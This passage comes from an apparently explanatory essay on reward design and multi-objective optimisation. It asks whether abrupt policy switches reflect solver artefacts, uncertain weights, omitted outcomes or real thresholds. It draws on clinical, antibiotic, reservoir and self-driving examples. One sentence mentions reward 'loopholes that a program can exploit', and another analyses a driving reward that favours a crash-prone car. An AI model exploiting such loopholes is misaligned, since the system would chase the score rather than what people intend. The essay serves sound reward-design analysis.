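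Their main clinical example is a decision aid for schizophrenia that considers symptom reduction, weight gain and quality of life. For a patient in a given condition, the method works out which weights on these outcomes make each treatment the best choice, rather than asking for the patient's weights and returning one recommendation. With three outcomes, the possible weights form a triangle, divided by borders where the best treatment changes.

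Patients may find a weight hard to interpret, so the weight at which the optimal treatment changes can be put to them as a question about trade-offs. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy's poster *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis* suggests telling a patient to take a certain treatment if they would trade up to 7 points of symptom reduction for 1 point of better functioning. This trade-off corresponds to weights of 7/8 on functioning and 1/8 on symptoms.

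Clinicians have good reason to treat such a switch as information about preferences. Two patients with the same condition and expected outcomes can want different treatments. Lizotte and colleagues conclude that when a patient's weights are close to a switch, two or more treatments perform about equally well. The patient can choose among them based on dosing schedule or cost. This advice assumes that the analysis includes the outcomes the patient cares about. An analysis of symptoms and functioning alone could show a tie between two drugs even if one caused much more weight gain.

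Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, note that medical researchers often see the reward's effect on the recommended policy as an opportunity to reflect patients' values. The paper also describes programs that return every treatment whose expected result is close to the best, so that clinicians and patients can choose among them on other grounds. But these programs exclude treatments that score clearly worse on the stated reward, even if a patient would prefer one for a reason the reward omits.

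Doctors treating a urinary tract infection usually have to prescribe before laboratory results arrive. Broad-spectrum antibiotics are more likely to work, but overusing them makes resistance more common in the population. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) computes antibiotic policies for a range of weights on these two concerns.

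The researchers used 15,806 samples from 13,682 women treated at two Boston hospitals between 2007 and 2016. Laboratories had tested each sample against all four antibiotics in the study, so the researchers knew which drugs would have worked, including those the doctors had not prescribed. They trained policies on samples from 2007 to 2013 and tested them on 3,941 later samples. The table compares the doctors with two of the policies.

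| | Prescribed a drug the infection resisted | Prescribed a broad-spectrum drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
| Policy with more weight on effectiveness | 9.0% | 28.2% |
| Policy with more weight on avoiding broad-spectrum drugs | 10.8% | 1.0% |

Both policies beat the doctors on both aims. A hospital choosing between them has to decide whether to accept one more ineffective prescription to avoid about 15 broad-spectrum ones. The policies tie when the weight on effectiveness is about 0.94.

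The optimal prescription switches at different weights for different patients. If the weight on effectiveness is ω, a broad-spectrum drug is optimal when it raises the chance of successful treatment by more than (1 − ω)/ω. At ω = 0.88, it has to raise the chance by more than about 13.6 percentage points. If the drug would raise a patient's chance from 80% to 90%, the prescription switches at ω = 0.91, and if it would raise the chance by 20 points, the prescription switches at 0.83. Total use of broad-spectrum drugs can therefore change gradually with ω even though each patient's prescription changes abruptly.

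### Ruling out the solver

If the solver has not found the optimal policy, a change in its output may not reflect the objective at all. Structural engineers face this problem in topology optimisation, where a program computes where to put material and leave holes in a design, such as a bridge. Finding the best design overall usually takes too much computation, so programs often return a local optimum, a design that no small alteration would improve.

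De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, show that the Pareto front in topology optimization consists of segments from several fronts of local optima. The full front can therefore have gaps that an optimal design may have to jump across. But a program could also produce a jump by finding one local optimum at one weight and an unrelated one at the next, even if the best design had hardly changed.

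Scoring both policies at the penalties on either side of the jump takes little computation and can distinguish an artefact from a real threshold. Suppose the solver had returned the high lake at a penalty of 1,000 and the middle lake at 1,001. At 1,001, the middle lake scores 46.98 but the high lake would have scored 49.97, so the solver missed a better policy. In the actual case, each policy scores higher than the other at the penalty for which the solver returned it.

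Raising the flood penalty should also never make floods more likely under the optimal policy, for the same reason that the best delivery plan only moves from safer to faster as the weight on speed rises. If floods do become more likely, the solver or its estimates are wrong. Estimates can cause this even when the search is exact. Lizotte and colleagues found that scores estimated from trial data by regression no longer had the convex shape that rules it out.

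If a jump disappears when the engineer uses a better solver or a different random seed, it was an artefact and provides no evidence about people's values. If it remains, it probably comes from the objective, which may be right or wrong. The reservoir model is small enough to solve exactly, and the exact solution still switches at 1,000.5.

### The range of plausible weights

The engineer can now check whether the switch falls within the range of uncertainty in the weights. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a way to find that range. For a trip planner, designers would list aims such as avoiding traffic and tolls, then keep asking why each one matters until they reach more basic aims, such as saving time and money. They would then choose a measure for each aim and set the weights by asking people to compare imaginary trips.

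Each answer rules out some of the weights. The method picks the next comparison so that either answer would remove a large share of the remaining weights. The result is a set of weights consistent with every answer so far.

For the reservoir, suppose the engineer starts with a range of 0 to 3,200 points for the flood penalty. The operators say they would accept one more flood in return for 1,600 points of extra power and crops, so the penalty is less than 1,600. They would refuse 800 points and accept 1,200, but cannot decide at 1,000, so the penalty is between 800 and 1,200.

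The switch is inside the range of plausible penalties, so the engineer cannot tell from the operators' answers which plan is better. If the switch had been at 2,000, the high lake would have been better at every plausible penalty, and the jump would not have affected the decision. Choosing the wrong plan would lose at most about 8 points a year. If every penalty in the range is equally likely, the expected loss is about 2 points, or $200,000, a year. The engineer can compare this with the cost of asking more questions.

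Shi and Knox's method asks only for comparisons that the earlier answers left open, which guarantees that the answers never conflict. As a result, a mistaken answer can exclude the true weights without any later answer exposing it. If the operators had wrongly refused the 1,200 points, the engineer would then have searched between 1,200 and 1,600. Repeating a few questions in different words would help catch such mistakes. Shi and Knox have not yet tested the method in experiments.

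The plausible range of weights can also depend on the kind of evidence. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) inferred weights from records of how clinicians took intensive-care patients off ventilators. The clinicians seemed to give more weight to stable vital signs, such as heart rate, than to the measures of oxygen supply that earlier hand-designed rewards had emphasised. If an engineer finds a similar conflict between what people say and what they do, the range should include the weights implied by each until there is a reason to trust one over the other.

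*Latent Utility Q-Learning for Preference-Adaptive Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Zitovsky, Zou and colleagues, 2023) keeps this uncertainty in the analysis. Its method uses questionnaires to estimate the weight each patient gives to different outcomes, such as physical function and relief from back pain. The paper also proves limits on how much a patient can lose because these estimates are uncertain. A clinic could use such a limit to decide whether a treatment is good enough without knowing the patient's exact weights.

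### Other reasonable aggregation rules

A weighted sum never selects the middle lake, so the engineer should check whether another reasonable rule would. De Weer and colleagues compare the weighted sum with two alternatives, one of which optimises a single aim and sets limits on the rest. For example, if the yearly chance of a flood had to stay at or below 2%, the middle lake would give the most power and irrigation.

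The other alternative, named after Pascoletti and Serafini, starts from a reference point and looks for the design closest to it in a chosen direction. For the reservoir, the reference point could combine the high lake's benefits with the low lake's flood risk. If we measure each shortfall as a fraction of the difference between the high and low lakes, the high lake's shortfall on flood risk and the low lake's shortfall on benefits are both 100%. The middle lake's larger shortfall is about 83%, so the rule chooses it. The designer's choice of direction still determines how the rule trades one aim against another.

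If the jump had appeared under every rule that people found reasonable, the engineer would have less reason to attribute it to the weighted sum. Here, two other rules can select a compromise, so the engineer should ask the operators whether they want it. They would prefer the middle lake to both others only if they valued cutting the flood risk from 5% to 2% at more than 33 points, but the further cut to 1% at less than 7. This would make sense if, for example, insurers refused to cover the valley when the risk was above 2%.

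Suppose the operators say that each percentage point matters equally. The weighted sum then describes their trade-off correctly, and the jump from high to low does not show that the objective wrongly excludes a compromise. If they had chosen the middle lake, the engineer would have found a fault in the aggregation rule that no value of the flood penalty could correct.

### Limits in physical units

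A real threshold usually corresponds to something people can name, such as a dose, a water level or a legal maximum. Yu and colleagues based their ventilator reward on a hospital's guidelines for removing a breathing tube. These require, among other things, a heart rate of at most 130 beats per minute and no more than 50% oxygen in the air the patient breathes.

Their reward subtracts a fixed penalty as soon as the oxygen setting goes above 50% for a patient who is off the ventilator, but the reward for a stable heart rate falls gradually, mostly between about 125 and 135 beats per minute. The recommendation could therefore change abruptly at the oxygen limit, and a clinician could trace the change to the guideline. We can't tell from the reward whether patients' needs also change sharply at 50%, because that is a medical question.

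For the reservoir, the optimal policy switches when the flood penalty reaches 1,000.5 points, equivalent to about $100 million. If no law, contract or physical limit applies at that sum, the jump is ordinary and occurs because one side of the trade-off has overtaken the other. If the law did set a maximum flood risk of 2%, the high lake would be unacceptable at any penalty, and the fact that it was optimal at 1,000 points would show that the objective was wrong. The engineer should then remove the high lake from the options instead of raising the penalty.

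### Outcomes that the objective omits or counts twice

Near a switch, even a small omitted harm can determine which plan is really better, so the engineer should list every important difference between the high and low lakes. Suppose a biologist points out that lowering the lake in spring would kill young fish downstream, with about the same harm under the middle and low plans. The operators value this harm at 3 to 9 points a year.

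Including the fish raises the flood penalty at which the best plan switches from a high lake to a low one, from 1,000.5 to between 1,075.5 and 1,225.5. If the harm to the fish is worth 9 points, the high lake is best for every flood penalty from 800 to 1,200. Asking about the fish may therefore settle the choice when further questions about floods could not. If the list had revealed no important omission, the engineer could have treated the two plans as nearly equal.

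An objective can also count the same outcome twice. If it gave full weight both to unmet irrigation and to the resulting crop losses, the high lake's 14-point advantage on irrigation would become 28, and the switch would move to about 1,350. Shi and Knox try to prevent this by diagramming which outcomes cause others. A program then searches for the cheapest set of measures that accounts for every outcome of interest, either directly or through all of its causes.

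Shi and Knox cite a 2023 study of rewards for self-driving cars by Knox and colleagues for three faults: duplicate terms, loopholes that a program can exploit, and rankings that differ from people's. Designers can check a driving reward for the last fault by looking at how it ranks outcomes that almost everyone would rank the same way. Suppose a reward gives 1 point for a completed trip, −10 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. A car that crashes on 5% of its trips and completes the rest averages 0.45 points per trip, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, as it would at any crash rate below one in eleven. The crash penalty is clearly too small, and designers can see this without varying a weight or observing a jump.

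### Asking people about both policies

People may find it easier to judge two policies than a flood penalty. The engineer could tell them that the high lake brings $4 million more a year in power and crops but floods the valley about once in 20 years, while the low lake floods it about once in 100 years. The engineer should also describe how each policy affects the fish.

If the objective is right, people's choices between the plans should match the cost they assign to a flood in other questions, and people whose cost is close to the switch should find the plans about equally good. Suppose 36 of 40 people whose costs are very close to the switch choose the high lake. If they were indifferent and chose at random, the chance of such a lopsided result would be less than one in a million. The engineer should then look for something the objective omits, or for a misleading description of the plans.

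People can also say whether they endorse the switch. Someone who would keep the lake high if a flood cost $90 million, but low if it cost $130 million, is making an ordinary trade-off. The engineer can then ask whether any amount of extra power would make the high lake acceptable. If none would, the person has a threshold or a strict priority, which a fixed penalty represents badly.

### Jumps that these tests cannot settle

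Suppose the farmers around the reservoir put the cost of a flood at $60 million, while the residents below the dam put it at $150 million. Even with the fish included, the farmers choose the high lake and the residents choose the low one. Each group's choice matches its own answers, so the objective describes both groups well, with a different penalty for each. The engineer still needs one penalty for the whole valley, and no further test of the jump can determine how much weight each group should get.

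Some limits are real but imprecise, and the factory's limit on solvent may be one of them. Asking people may confirm that the policy should switch without showing exactly where.

With a large neural network, the engineer may not be able to rule out the solver as the cause of the jump. If three of five training runs show a jump and two don't, either group may have missed the optimal policy. Scoring every trained policy at both weights can show that a run missed the optimal policy, but it can't show that no better policy exists.

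An engineer can check for omitted outcomes only if someone thinks of them. If no biologist had mentioned the fish, the residents and operators would have judged two incomplete descriptions, and their approval would not have revealed the harm.
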